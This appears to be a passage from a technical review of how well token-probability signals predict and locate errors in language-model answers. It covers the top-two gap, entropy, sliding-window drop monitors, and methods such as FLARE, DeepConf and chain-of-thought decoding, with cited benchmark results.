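Which rule works better depends on the model and the task. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) compares confidence scores on answers from four Gemini and GPT models. It includes the mean gap over all tokens but not the minimum gap. The closest alternative is the lowest probability of any token in the answer, but comparing that with the mean gap changes both the signal and the rule. The entropy scores allow a cleaner comparison because they include both the average over the tokens and the value for the least certain token. The table gives AUROC for code (1,052 programming problems) and BigMath (1,000 maths questions).

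| Model and task | Mean gap | Lowest token probability | Entropy, average | Entropy, least certain token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, code | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, code | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, code | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini, BigMath | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

On code from the two Gemini models, the worst token was a much better guide than the average. Dilution could explain this, since a program can fail because of one wrong token among hundreds of routine ones. On BigMath, GPT-4o-mini's worst token was barely better than guessing. Length may be the reason, because the product of all the token probabilities, which falls with every added token, also did badly there, with an AUROC of 0.53, but reached 0.79 when corrected for length.

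The better-calibrated score was worse at ranking Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs, which passed their tests 87% of the time. The mean gap was close to that pass rate, with an average calibration error of 0.06, but it ranked the programs poorly. The lowest token probability ranked them better, but its calibration error was 0.73. It was probably too low throughout, in which case its typical value was about 0.14.

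### The UQLM scorer and its origin

UQLM, an open-source library from CVS Health, where Chauhan and colleagues did their work, implements the mean gap in this comparison. Its probability-margin scorer gets an answer from a model, along with at least two candidate tokens per position (five in the documentation's example). It subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest at each position, then averages the differences over the whole response to get a score between 0 and 1. The average gives punctuation, stock phrases and the token that decides the answer equal weight, so the dilution problem fully applies.

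The CVS Health documentation credits the idea to "Farr, C." and a 2024 paper on semantic embeddings, which appears to be a mistake. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduces the library, calls the scorer "likelihood margin" and instead credits *RED-CT* (2024), by David Farr, Manzonelli and colleagues.

But *RED-CT* defines a different score. In that system a large model labels texts, for example by whether a tweet is for or against a politician, and experts check the least certain labels before a smaller model trains on them. The score is the difference between the two highest log probabilities among the tokens that stand for the permitted labels:

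$$C = \ln p_{\text{best label}} - \ln p_{\text{second label}}$$

This measure is the gap between two log probabilities at one token, with candidates limited to a short list. UQLM considers the whole vocabulary and averages the gap between probabilities over every token. Wang and Zhou's chain-of-thought decoding, released six months before *RED-CT*, uses a formula much closer to UQLM's but averages only over the tokens of the final answer.

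### Using only the first answer token

A monitor doesn't need to average when the whole answer is one token, such as "for" or "against", as in *RED-CT*. The gap at that token compares the possible answers directly. In a follow-up, *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024) sorted labels from least to most confident and measured how quickly a person working down the list would find the wrong ones. On a scale where random checking scores 50, *RED-CT*'s log gap averaged 64.2 across three models and three tasks, versus 57.9 for the top probability. Adding up the log gaps of the models that chose the same label raised the average to 66.8.

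For longer answers, the first token may have little bearing on the choice. An answer that opens with "The" can have a gap near 1 at that token even when the rest is doubtful. Labels can also share their first token. Suppose a bank sorts messages into "card arrival", "card not working" and "cash withdrawal". The first token separates "card" from "cash", and the second separates "arrival" from "not", so a monitor that uses only the first token's gap would miss a near-tie between the two card labels. After "card not", only "working" is possible, so the third token adds no information.

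Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, arrange classification labels in a tree and score only the positions where they branch. They tested eleven open-weight models on five datasets with between 3 and 151 labels. On the three largest label sets, this method cut generation steps by 88% to 96%, and it performed about as well as scoring every token of every label. Replacing each label with a one-token code also kept the ranking of right and wrong answers, but accuracy fell by 3 to 6 percentage points on average. Their scores use token probabilities, not specifically the top-two gap.

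### Grouping tokens into words

Averaging can also hide a near-tie inside a single word. If "Bar" has a gap of 0.10 and "ack" has a gap of 0.99, the mean for "Barack" is 0.545. A monitor can instead give each word its smallest gap and then average over words:

$$G_w = \min_{t \in w} g_t, \qquad \bar{G} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=1}^{W} G_w$$

where $W$ is the number of words. The score for "Barack" is then 0.10, and a word no longer counts more because it has more pieces. The average can still dilute a single doubtful word in a long text, and the minimum inside each word makes long words a little more likely to score low.

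Even $G_w$ isn't the gap between the two most likely words. Multiplying the probabilities of its pieces gives the probability of the word the model wrote, but the log usually contains only the first piece of the runner-up. If the model wrote "Canberra" and the runner-up was "Syd", the log doesn't include the probability that "ney" would have come next. To get that probability, the monitor would have to run the model again from "Syd".

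### Chain-of-thought decoding

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) gives the most detailed test of averaging the top-two gap over the answer alone. The paper studied whether a model could work through a problem without being told to reason step by step, and it used the gap to choose among several attempts at the same question, not to flag errors.

The method gives the model a question followed by "A:". It takes the ten most probable first tokens, starts one attempt, or path, from each, and continues every path greedily to the end. It then locates the final answer in each path and averages the gap over the answer's tokens. If $A_k$ is the set of answer tokens in path $k$, the score is

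$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{t \in A_k} \left(p_{t,(1)} - p_{t,(2)}\right)$$

The answer comes from the path with the highest score. In one example, a customer buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The greedy path gives $60 straight away, with a score of 0.029. Several other paths also give $60, with scores below 0.06, so a majority vote would have chosen that answer. The path that starts with the tenth most likely token calculates the price step by step and reaches the correct answer, $64, with a score of 0.994.

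Wang and Zhou found that the highest-scoring path contained step-by-step working for 88 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K. On these questions, PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, was right 44% of the time with greedy decoding and 72% of the time with the highest-scoring path. With the path that had the highest average logprob over the whole text, it was right 51% of the time. They found that using the top probability in place of the gap was slightly worse.

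They tested PaLM-2 in four sizes, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test set for two of these models, with and without an added instruction to reason step by step. "Highest total gap" means adding the scores of all paths that reach the same answer and picking the answer with the largest sum.

| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
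| Majority vote, ten samples | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Path with the highest gap | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| Answer with the highest total gap | 25.3% | 64.1% |
| Instruction, one answer | 17.5% | 75.1% |
| Instruction, majority vote | 39.4% | 85.3% |
| Instruction, highest gap | 40.2% | 78.6% |
| Instruction, highest total gap | 48.4% | 87.0% |

Without the instruction, the gap helped both models greatly. With the instruction, most of PaLM-2's paths presumably contained working already, and choosing the single path with the highest gap did worse than a majority vote. The total gap, which combines confidence with agreement between paths, did best. The gains also shrank on harder made-up tasks. Wang and Zhou found few correct paths on these tasks when a solution needed three or more steps.

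These results are limited evidence for monitoring because chain-of-thought decoding compares ten paths for one question, whereas a monitor has to compare single answers to different questions. Much of the benefit also came from finding a path that included reasoning steps, so a high gap partly reflected whether the model had reasoned before answering. A wrong answer could also have a larger gap than a right one. When asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, PaLM-2 answered "odd" on the greedy path with a gap of 0.117, and gave the correct answer, "even", on another path with a gap of 0.0.

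Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) later found smaller gains in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*. They applied the method to two models that had already had further training, Gemma 2 2B and a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on a reasoning model's output. On GSM8K, Qwen's accuracy rose from 53.7% to 58.5% and Gemma's from 85.6% to 89.2%. On MultiArith, Gemma gained less than a point and Qwen lost 1.7 points. Each result required ten paths per question, so generation took about ten times as much computation.

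van Niekerk and colleagues then used the gap in training instead. They ranked the ten paths for each question by their scores and trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones, without any correct answers to learn from. Qwen then reached 58.6% on GSM8K with a single greedy answer, although on MultiArith it was still 1.4 points below its starting accuracy.

### Finding the answer in the text

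To average over the answer alone, the software has to identify which tokens belong to the answer. A common method is to take the last number in the text for maths, or the last option the model names for multiple choice. Wang and Zhou describe another method, which van Niekerk and colleagues also use. The software adds "So the answer is" to the end of the text, lets the model continue, and searches the original text for the answer the model gives.

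The search can find the wrong place. If the answer to the glasses problem were 60, it could match the "60" in "60% of the price". It would also miss the first occurrence of an answer that the model wrote as "sixty" before repeating it in digits. Even a correct match may not be the most useful one. The working for the glasses problem ends with "80 - 16 = 64" and then states that the customer needs to pay $64. The model calculates the first 64 and mostly copies it for the second. A wrong result could have a small gap where the model calculates it and a gap near 1 where the model repeats it. Taking the last number would measure the gap at the copy. Experiments would have to show which part of the reasoning is more informative.

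Free text often has no single answer to find, and Wang and Zhou warn that the gap may be less precise for open-ended answers. When Chauhan and colleagues had models write paragraphs about rivers and mushrooms, the responses averaged about 32 separate claims each. The researchers extracted the claims and scored each one, for example by checking whether other responses to the same prompt supported it. They didn't use the mean gap or the lowest token probability for these texts.

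A gap monitor could also score each claim separately, but it would have to match the claim to its tokens. This is difficult when the step that extracts claims rewrites "It also flows through Peru" as "The Amazon flows through Peru". Scoring whole sentences avoids the matching, though a sentence may contain several claims.

Structured records have clearer boundaries. Suppose a model turns an invoice into a record with fields for the supplier, date and total. The record has 60 tokens, of which 50 are brackets, field names and other fixed parts with gaps of 1. The other ten are the values, and their gaps are those of the ten-token answer above. Averaged over the whole record, the gap is 0.981. Averaged over the values, it is 0.887. If the total takes up four tokens, including the near-tie, the mean for that field alone is about 0.75 and its minimum is 0.05. Scoring each field separately also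 tells the reviewer which one to check. (This won't work for records that a model produces as tool-call arguments in OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, since those come without logprobs.)

A missing field has no value tokens to score. If the model leaves out an invoice's due date, any small gap that hints at the omission would be at the token where it closed the record instead of starting another field. A monitor that ignores brackets and commas would miss that gap.

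## Detecting a drop in confidence during generation

A monitor can detect a drop in confidence by comparing the latest gaps between the top two token probabilities with earlier ones. Unlike the mean or minimum gap, a drop depends on the order of the tokens. The monitor can run while the model is generating, so software can respond before the answer is finished, for example by looking up a fact, ending the attempt or pausing to ask a person.

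### A low level and a drop

A level rule compares confidence with a fixed number, while a drop rule compares it with confidence earlier in the same answer. Suppose a model translates a contract and its gaps average about 0.60 throughout, because many phrasings are acceptable. A level rule that flags gaps below 0.65 would flag nearly the whole text, but a drop rule that flags falls of more than 0.30 would flag none of it. In another text, the gaps average 0.98 for two paragraphs and then 0.66 for a sentence about a date. The drop rule flags that sentence because the average fell by 0.32, but the level rule doesn't because 0.66 is above 0.65.

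A drop rule adjusts for text that has many harmless near-ties, but it misses an answer in which the model was uncertain from the first word, because confidence was never high enough to fall. Researchers often write that confidence "drops below a threshold" when their method tests only its current level, so readers can't tell from a method's name which kind of rule it uses.

### A sliding-window monitor

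A simple drop monitor needs three settings: a window of $w$ tokens, a baseline of $B$ tokens and a limit $d$. At each new token it does the following:

1. Compute the top-two gap $g_t$.
2. Average the latest $w$ gaps to get the window average $m_t$.
3. Average the $B$ gaps before that window to get the baseline $b_t$.
4. Fire if the window average is more than $d$ below the baseline.
5. After firing, flag the tokens in the window and stop updating the baseline until the window average recovers.

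In symbols, the test is

$$m_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} g_{t-i}, \qquad b_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=w}^{w+B-1} g_{t-i}, \qquad \text{fire if } b_t - m_t > d$$

The last step prevents a long dip from raising a new flag at every token and the low gaps from lowering the baseline.

In an invented example, the baseline is 0.90, the window is four tokens and the limit on the drop is 0.30. If the latest gaps are 0.30, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.25, their average is 0.40, which is 0.50 below the baseline, so the monitor fires. If the gaps before these were all 0.90, it would have first fired at the second token, when the window average was 0.575. If the latest gaps are instead 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.95, their average is 0.725, which is only 0.175 below the baseline. The monitor doesn't fire, even though the token with the 0.05 gap may be a wrong digit in a price.

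Averaging causes this miss. When the other gaps in the window equal the baseline, a single gap of $g$ lowers the window average by $(b-g)/w$. With a baseline of 0.90 and a window of four, that is at most 0.225, so one token alone can't reach the limit of 0.30. A window of two would catch the digit, because 0.05 and 0.95 average 0.50, which is 0.40 below the baseline, but it would also flag many isolated choices between synonyms. An operator who cares most about numbers could keep the longer window and add a separate rule for tokens that contain digits.

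The monitor can also miss a slow decline, because the baseline falls along with the gap. Suppose the gap falls by 0.01 per token, from 0.90 to 0.40 over 50 tokens. With a window of four tokens and a baseline of the 20 tokens before it, the two averages never differ by more than 0.12. A level rule would catch this decline, so the two rules work better together. The monitor also can't fire in the first few tokens, before it has a baseline.

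### Looking something up after one unlikely token

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, an early system that searches for documents when a model seems to lack a fact. The model drafts its next sentence, and the software checks the probability of each token separately instead of averaging them. If any token's probability is below a threshold, the software runs a search and has the model write the sentence again with the results in its prompt. Otherwise it keeps the draft.

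In one example, the draft wrongly gives Joe Biden's university as the University of Pennsylvania instead of the University of Delaware. Searching for the whole sentence might return misleading pages, so FLARE removes the low-probability words from the query or turns them into a question, such as which university Biden attended.

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with a GPT-3.5 model on up to 500 questions from each dataset. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where a question requires combining facts from different Wikipedia articles, 51.0% of answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 39.4% with a single search at the start and 28.2% with no search. Most of this gain didn't depend on the confidence trigger, since searching at every sentence, with the full draft as the query, gave 48.8%.

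On that dataset, the trigger mainly saved searches, since accuracy stopped improving once FLARE searched for more than 60% of sentences. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, accuracy fell when FLARE searched for more than half of sentences, probably because unneeded documents distracted the model. Triggering on 40% to 80% of sentences usually worked well. A search engine can handle that many requests, but few organisations could have people check that share of a model's sentences. An unnecessary search also takes little time, so a trigger that is good enough for FLARE may raise too many false alarms for human review.

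Later systems changed what triggers a search. *CtrlA* (2024) takes its confidence score from the model's hidden states instead of its token probabilities. It ignores very common words and anything already mentioned in the answer. Applying the same filter to a gap monitor would remove many harmless near-ties. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) trains a separate component to predict when the model will need a document, then waits for more context before writing the query.

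### Ending a long attempt early

Reasoning models can generate many thousands of tokens before they answer. A rule that reacts to one unlikely token would fire in almost every attempt, so DeepConf, the method in *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), averages confidence over a window of 2,048 tokens. It generates many attempts at one problem, abandons the less confident ones and takes a vote among the rest.

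Its signal isn't the top-two gap. For each token, DeepConf takes the $k$ most probable candidates and averages their logprobs, with the sign reversed:

$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p_{t,(j)}$$

DeepConf's confidence score is high when the lower-ranked candidates have very little probability. With $k=4$, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 3.46. A tie with 0.4999 for each of the top two tokens and 0.0001 for each of the others gives 4.95. DeepConf would therefore rate the tie as more confident, even though the gap between its top two tokens is 0, compared with 0.96 in the first example. This makes DeepConf's results weak evidence about a monitor that looks for near-ties.

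DeepConf sets a separate confidence threshold for each problem. It first generates 16 complete attempts and records the lowest average confidence in any window of each. The stricter version, DeepConf-low, sets a threshold that only about the top 10% of these attempts would pass, and DeepConf-high sets one that about 90% would pass. DeepConf then generates more attempts, ending each one as soon as its window average falls below the threshold. It chooses the answer by a vote among the completed attempts, weighted by confidence. Generation stops when one answer has at least 95% of the weight or the number of attempts reaches 512.

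The table compares DeepConf-low with an ordinary majority vote among 512 attempts, on problems from mathematics competitions.

| Model and competition | Majority vote | DeepConf-low | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 92.4% | 55.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 84.7% |
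| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76.2% |

DeepConf-low saved a large share of the computation in every row, and accuracy usually rose or changed little. But its threshold wouldn't suit human review. About nine in ten attempts fall below it by design, so a monitor that applied it to single answers would flag most of them. Setting the threshold would also require 16 extra answers to each question.

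The results also give little evidence that a local dip is much more informative than a plain average. Fu and colleagues compared several scores over 23 combinations of model and dataset, using each score to select the most confident 10% of completed attempts and then taking a vote among them. Ranking attempts by their least confident 2,048-token window gave an average accuracy of 84.4%, compared with 83.9% for mean confidence and 83.0% for a majority vote without any filter. Shorter windows did slightly worse, with 84.0% for 1,024 tokens and 83.5% for 512.

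Filtering by confidence can also remove the right answer. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, ranking attempts by their least confident window and keeping the top 10% reduced accuracy from 82.6% to 77.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to problems where the model was confident in a wrong answer.

The window also has to fit the length of the text, because a window longer than the answer only gives the average of all tokens so far. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) used a 64-token window when it tested DeepConf on GSM8K, because those problems need far less reasoning.

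### Asking the model to check its work

Ending an attempt wastes the work already done, and the attempt may contain only a small mistake. Zeng, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reflective Confidence*, use the same kind of window, but when its average falls below the threshold, their software pauses the attempt and gives the model a new prompt with the problem, the working so far and an instruction to find and correct any errors. It then adds the model's reply to the working and lets generation continue.

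The threshold is again a level, the 10th percentile of the lowest window averages in the warm-up attempts. (The printed formula for token confidence lacks DeepConf's minus sign. Taken literally, it would give an even split among the candidates a higher score than a near-certain choice, so this is probably a misprint.)

They tested the method with Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. With 32 attempts per problem, 16 of them for the warm-up, it solved 25 problems (83.3%), compared with 22 (73.3%) for their version of DeepConf and 21 (70.0%) for a majority vote. It used 18.0 million tokens, compared with 15.6 million for DeepConf and 16.7 million for the majority vote. The methods differ by only three or four problems, so chance could account for much of the difference. The majority-vote score may also be low, since Fu and colleagues reported 82.6% for a majority vote with the same model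 and competition, though with 512 attempts.

Zeng and colleagues also tried going back to the last sentence and generating again from there, without asking for a review. This solved 76.7% of the problems. Among interrupted attempts, 65.8% reached the right answer after a review and 35.4% after regenerating without one. Neither figure measures the share of errors repaired, because some of these attempts might have reached the right answer without interruption, and the experiment did not test how many would have.

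The paper also does not show that the timing mattered. Asking the model to review its work at random points might have helped as much as asking when confidence was low. In the one case the paper describes in detail, confidence fell while the model was going back and forth over what a "maximal" arrangement of chips on a grid meant. A reviewer could have seen this hesitation by reading the text, whereas a false statement made without hesitation is harder to spot.

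### Rules for a finished answer

A direct test for a drop appears in the work of Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*. Their method divides a finished answer into steps, such as sentences, and gives each step the average probability of its tokens, $s_t$. It then checks the sequence against rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a measurement changes over time. Two of the rules they found for wrong answers are

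$$\text{SharpDrop: } s_t - s_{t-1} \le -\varepsilon \text{ at some step}$$

$$\text{EndLow: } s_t \le \mu \text{ at some step near the end}$$

SharpDrop detects a fall in confidence from one step to the next, while EndLow tests the level of confidence in the last part of the answer. Each rule gives a margin, the amount by which the answer meets or fails it. For step scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.70 and 0.90, the largest fall is 0.23, so with $\varepsilon = 0.15$ SharpDrop holds by a margin of 0.08. The method converts these margins into probabilities and combines them into one confidence score. It learns the rules and their limits from answers already marked right or wrong, and a small neural network adjusts the limits to each question.

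Mao and colleagues tested this method with three models on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. The table compares it with a plain average of token-level confidence on three of the four datasets: CLadder (causal reasoning), GAOKAO-Math, and BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks). Lower calibration error is better.

| Model and dataset | Calibration error, average | Calibration error, rules | AUROC, average | AUROC, rules |
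|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CLadder | 0.200 | 0.035 | 0.718 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, GAOKAO-Math | 0.150 | 0.109 | 0.800 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B, BIG-Bench Hard | 0.339 | 0.052 | 0.536 | 0.650 |
| Llama-3-8B, CLadder | 0.402 | 0.009 | 0.507 | 0.519 |

The rules greatly improved calibration but often ranked answers little better than the average did. Part of the calibration gain probably comes from training the rules on marked answers, since the plain average had no such training. A score can be well calibrated and still not help a reviewer choose which answers to check. For example, a score that gave every answer the model's overall accuracy would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5. Llama's result on CLadder, in the last row, is close to that.

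The strongest evidence for the rules comes from BIG-Bench Hard. Even a version with the same limits for every question reached an AUROC of 0.643 with Qwen3-8B, so the sequence of step scores contained information missing from the average. However, the score combines several rules, and the experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of SharpDrop.

The rules for wrong answers were similar across datasets. For Qwen3-8B, the average overlap between the rules for two datasets was 0.81 for wrong answers and 0.47 for right ones, where 1 means identical sets. But the best limits varied a lot from question to question. An operator could reuse the form of a drop rule on a new task, but would have to calibrate its limit there.

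### Watching for a decline across many answers

Confidence can also fall across a stream of answers, for example when users start to ask harder questions. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) estimate a model's accuracy on a category of questions. They compute entropy at each token from the top 20 candidates, then summarise each answer's entropy values with statistics such as the mean, the maximum and several percentiles. A small classifier uses these statistics to predict the chance that the answer is right, and they average its predictions across the category to estimate accuracy.

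This method can't detect a drop in confidence during a single answer. It has no window or trigger within the answer, and its summary doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. Its output shows operators which kinds of question need attention.

The experiments used nine models and ten collections of science and mathematics questions. After training on two collections, one easy and one hard, the classifier estimated accuracy on the other eight with an average error of 3 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. On open-ended requests from real users, where another language model graded the answers, the estimates clearly tracked the grades for only four of the nine models.

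A method can give good estimates for a category without being good at flagging single answers. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found almost no relation between a classifier's error on categories and its AUROC on individual answers. They attribute this to errors in the individual predictions cancelling out in the average. An operator could use such a method to decide which type of request needs more human review, but would need another signal to choose which answers to review.

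### Whether a dip marks a change in the likely answer

A small gap means that the model could easily have chosen a different token, but the final answer may be the same either way. Researchers can test this by resampling. They stop an answer at some token, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often each final answer occurs. Repeating this at each token shows how the likely answer changes as the text grows. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) used this method to find "forking tokens", where a different choice leads to very different outcomes. Some of them were punctuation marks, which a monitor might otherwise ignore as formatting.

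Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, repeated the analysis with far more samples, on 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters. With few samples, the share of each final answer jumped up and down from token to token. With hundreds of samples, most of the jumps disappeared. The curves became nearly smooth, apart from sharp changes at a few forking points. The remaining noise shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as random sampling error should. (An AI agent did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction, according to the paper.)

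The top-two gap comes directly from the model's probabilities, so dips in it aren't sampling error. But if the likely answer changes at only a few points, most near-ties in a long text can't determine the answer.

The definitions also give a limit on how much the likely answer can change at one token. Let $o_t$ be the distribution of final answers before the model chooses token $t$, and $o_t^{(v)}$ the distribution if it chooses candidate $v$. Then

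$$o_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\, o_t^{(v)}$$

Once the model has chosen a token $c$, the distribution becomes $o_t^{(c)}$. The part of $o_t$ that came through $c$ stays the same, so only the rest can move:

$$\text{change in the answer distribution} \;\le\; 1 - p_t(c)$$

Here the change is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that moves from some answers to others. Under greedy decoding, $p_t(c)$ is the top probability, which is at least as large as the gap $g$, so the change is at most $1-g$. If the gap is 0.95, the change at that token is at most 0.05, provided the continuations are sampled from the same probabilities. When the gap is small, the change may be large or small.

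In the football puzzle, the harmless word "At" had a probability of 0.252, so it could change the answer distribution by at most 0.748, but the real change was probably close to zero. The wrong word "left" had a probability of 0.773, so it could change the distribution by at most 0.227. The model was already likely to make that mistake before it reached the word. When a model makes an error in nearly every continuation, the answer distribution barely changes as the error is written, so there is almost no fork.

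Resampling takes too much computation for routine monitoring, since analysing one chain of reasoning can take millions of tokens. An operator could save some of this work by resampling only where the gap is small. Resampling at widely spaced positions can miss a fork, which may be only one token wide. When Bigelow and colleagues sampled every 16 tokens instead of every four, their average error near forks rose from 0.067 to 0.159.

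### Whether a drop locates an error

FLARE and DeepConf both improved final accuracy, but a method can do that without locating any mistakes. DeepConf only has to discard more wrong attempts than right ones. A low window average could reflect a hard problem or a confused approach, and the false step could be anywhere in the attempt. Even if the error were inside the window, a reviewer would have to search 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, to find it.

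To test directly whether a monitor's flags locate errors, researchers need answers in which someone has marked the first wrong step. They can then count how often the flags fall near that step and compare this with the same number of flags placed at random. They also need to count the flags in correct answers, because a monitor that flags text near every error may flag text just as often where nothing is wrong.

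The experiment by Wen and colleagues, described earlier, gives some evidence that uncertainty helps to locate errors. When they marked the 10% of a response with the highest entropy, they found the first wrong step more often than the roughly 10% of cases expected from random marking. But they ranked steps by their level of entropy and didn't test for a fall in confidence from an earlier baseline.

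## How well the gap predicts errors in short answers, translation and code

Researchers usually test token-level confidence on whole outputs and don't try to locate errors within them. They mark many short answers right or wrong and check whether the wrong ones have lower confidence scores. Few of these tests include the top-two gap, so much of the evidence comes from related measures, mainly top probability and entropy.

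### Classification and multiple choice

A gap monitor should work best when a single token decides the answer, because the second most likely token is then a different answer rather than another way to phrase the same one. In the test by Farr and colleagues described earlier, the log gap between labels brought wrong labels to a reviewer sooner than the top probability did.

Results are less consistent when the model writes out its reasoning before it picks an option. In tests by Mao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's average token-level confidence predicted errors well on one dataset and hardly at all on another. The average covers every token of the reasoning, so these results are weak evidence of how well the gap at the token that names the chosen option predicts errors.

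### Short answers from commercial models

In 2023, Varshney and others had GPT-3.5 write short articles and found more false statements where the model had given key words a low probability. The same year, Huang and colleagues compared a range of uncertainty measures in *Look Before You Leap* and concluded that they could help find both false answers and faulty programs. Neither paper established how well such measures predict errors for other models and questions, and later tests have found large differences.

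Chauhan and colleagues' comparison is the most direct test of the mean top-two gap, and it also covers five sets of short-answer questions. A Gemini model graded each answer against a reference answer. Two people checked 400 of its grades and agreed with 98.8% and 96.2% of them, so the labels are fairly reliable. The table gives the AUROC of the mean gap, with the share of correct answers in brackets.

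| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath (maths) | 0.74 (94%) | 0.71 (93%) | 0.82 (40%) | 0.82 (45%) |
| OpenR1-Math (maths) | 0.70 (89%) | 0.59 (92%) | 0.76 (25%) | 0.68 (24%) |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 0.66 (84%) | 0.66 (84%) | 0.59 (78%) | 0.59 (75%) |
| HotpotQA (facts) | 0.75 (93%) | 0.72 (94%) | 0.71 (93%) | 0.74 (89%) |
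| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.60 (31%) | 0.54 (54%) | 0.81 (27%) | 0.66 (8%) |

The mean gap predicted errors better than chance in all 20 cases, with an average AUROC of 0.69. But on SimpleQA it was useful for GPT-4o and nearly useless for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an operator can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mean gap was probably close to 1 for almost every answer, right or wrong, which would explain why it couldn't rank them. The model answered 54% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so a gap of 1 on every answer would give a calibration error of 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, the same as the measured error.

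Chauhan and colleagues also had the model answer each question ten more times and measured how far the new answers supported the original. This measure reached an AUROC of 0.85, so the model's wrong answers were often unstable even though the tokens in them had large gaps. The model may settle on an answer in its hidden reasoning and only copy it into the visible text, while a fresh attempt repeats the reasoning and can reach a different answer. This could explain both results, but the experiment didn't test it.

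Entropy predicted errors slightly better than the gap on the same answers. The five question sets and the code problems give 24 pairs of model and task. Average entropy had the higher AUROC in 14 of them, the mean gap in one, and the two tied in nine. The largest difference was 0.06, for GPT-4o-mini on SimpleQA.

Combining the gap with other token-probability scores doesn't help much. Chauhan and colleagues trained classifiers on six such scores, including the mean gap, average entropy and the lowest token probability. On the short answers, the best classifier beat the best single score in only 11 of 20 cases, probably because the scores contain much the same information.

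### Entropy at the first token of an answer

Averaging uncertainty over all the tokens in an answer can obscure uncertainty at the one token that determines the answer. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) avoid this by measuring entropy only at the first token. They argue that when a model answers a factual question, the first token usually commits it to a name or value, so its uncertainty about the answer should show there.

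Their method has the model write one answer with greedy decoding. The software skips blank space, punctuation and set phrases such as "Answer:" to find the first token with content. It takes the 100 most probable candidates at that position, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and computes

$$\varphi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the rescaled probabilities. The score is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 candidates are equally likely.

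Gabriel and Wang compared this with a method that needs much more computation. It samples ten further answers, uses a natural language inference model to group those with the same meaning, and takes the share of samples that agree with the greedy answer. They also asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. They tested three open-weight models on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, two collections of factual questions. A larger Qwen model judged whether the answers were correct.

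| Model and questions | Share correct | AUROC, first-token score | AUROC, agreement of samples | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 27% | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.632 |
| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 25% | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.701 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 19% | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 64% | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.614 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 62% | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.696 |
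| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 52% | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.774 |

The first-token score averaged 0.820, and agreement between samples averaged 0.793. The difference was statistically significant in just three of the six cases, so Gabriel and Wang claim only that their score matches sampling. That is still useful because the score requires one answer, while sampling requires eleven and the inference model.

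The two signals also overlapped, with correlations from 0.54 to 0.76, and combining them raised AUROC by only 0.021 on average over the first-token score alone. If a model's probability is split between several answers, the first token's probabilities show this directly, while sampling estimates it from repeated answers. This explanation assumes that the model selects its answer at the first visible token. That may not be true of a model with hidden reasoning, and the SimpleQA results for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that it sometimes isn't.

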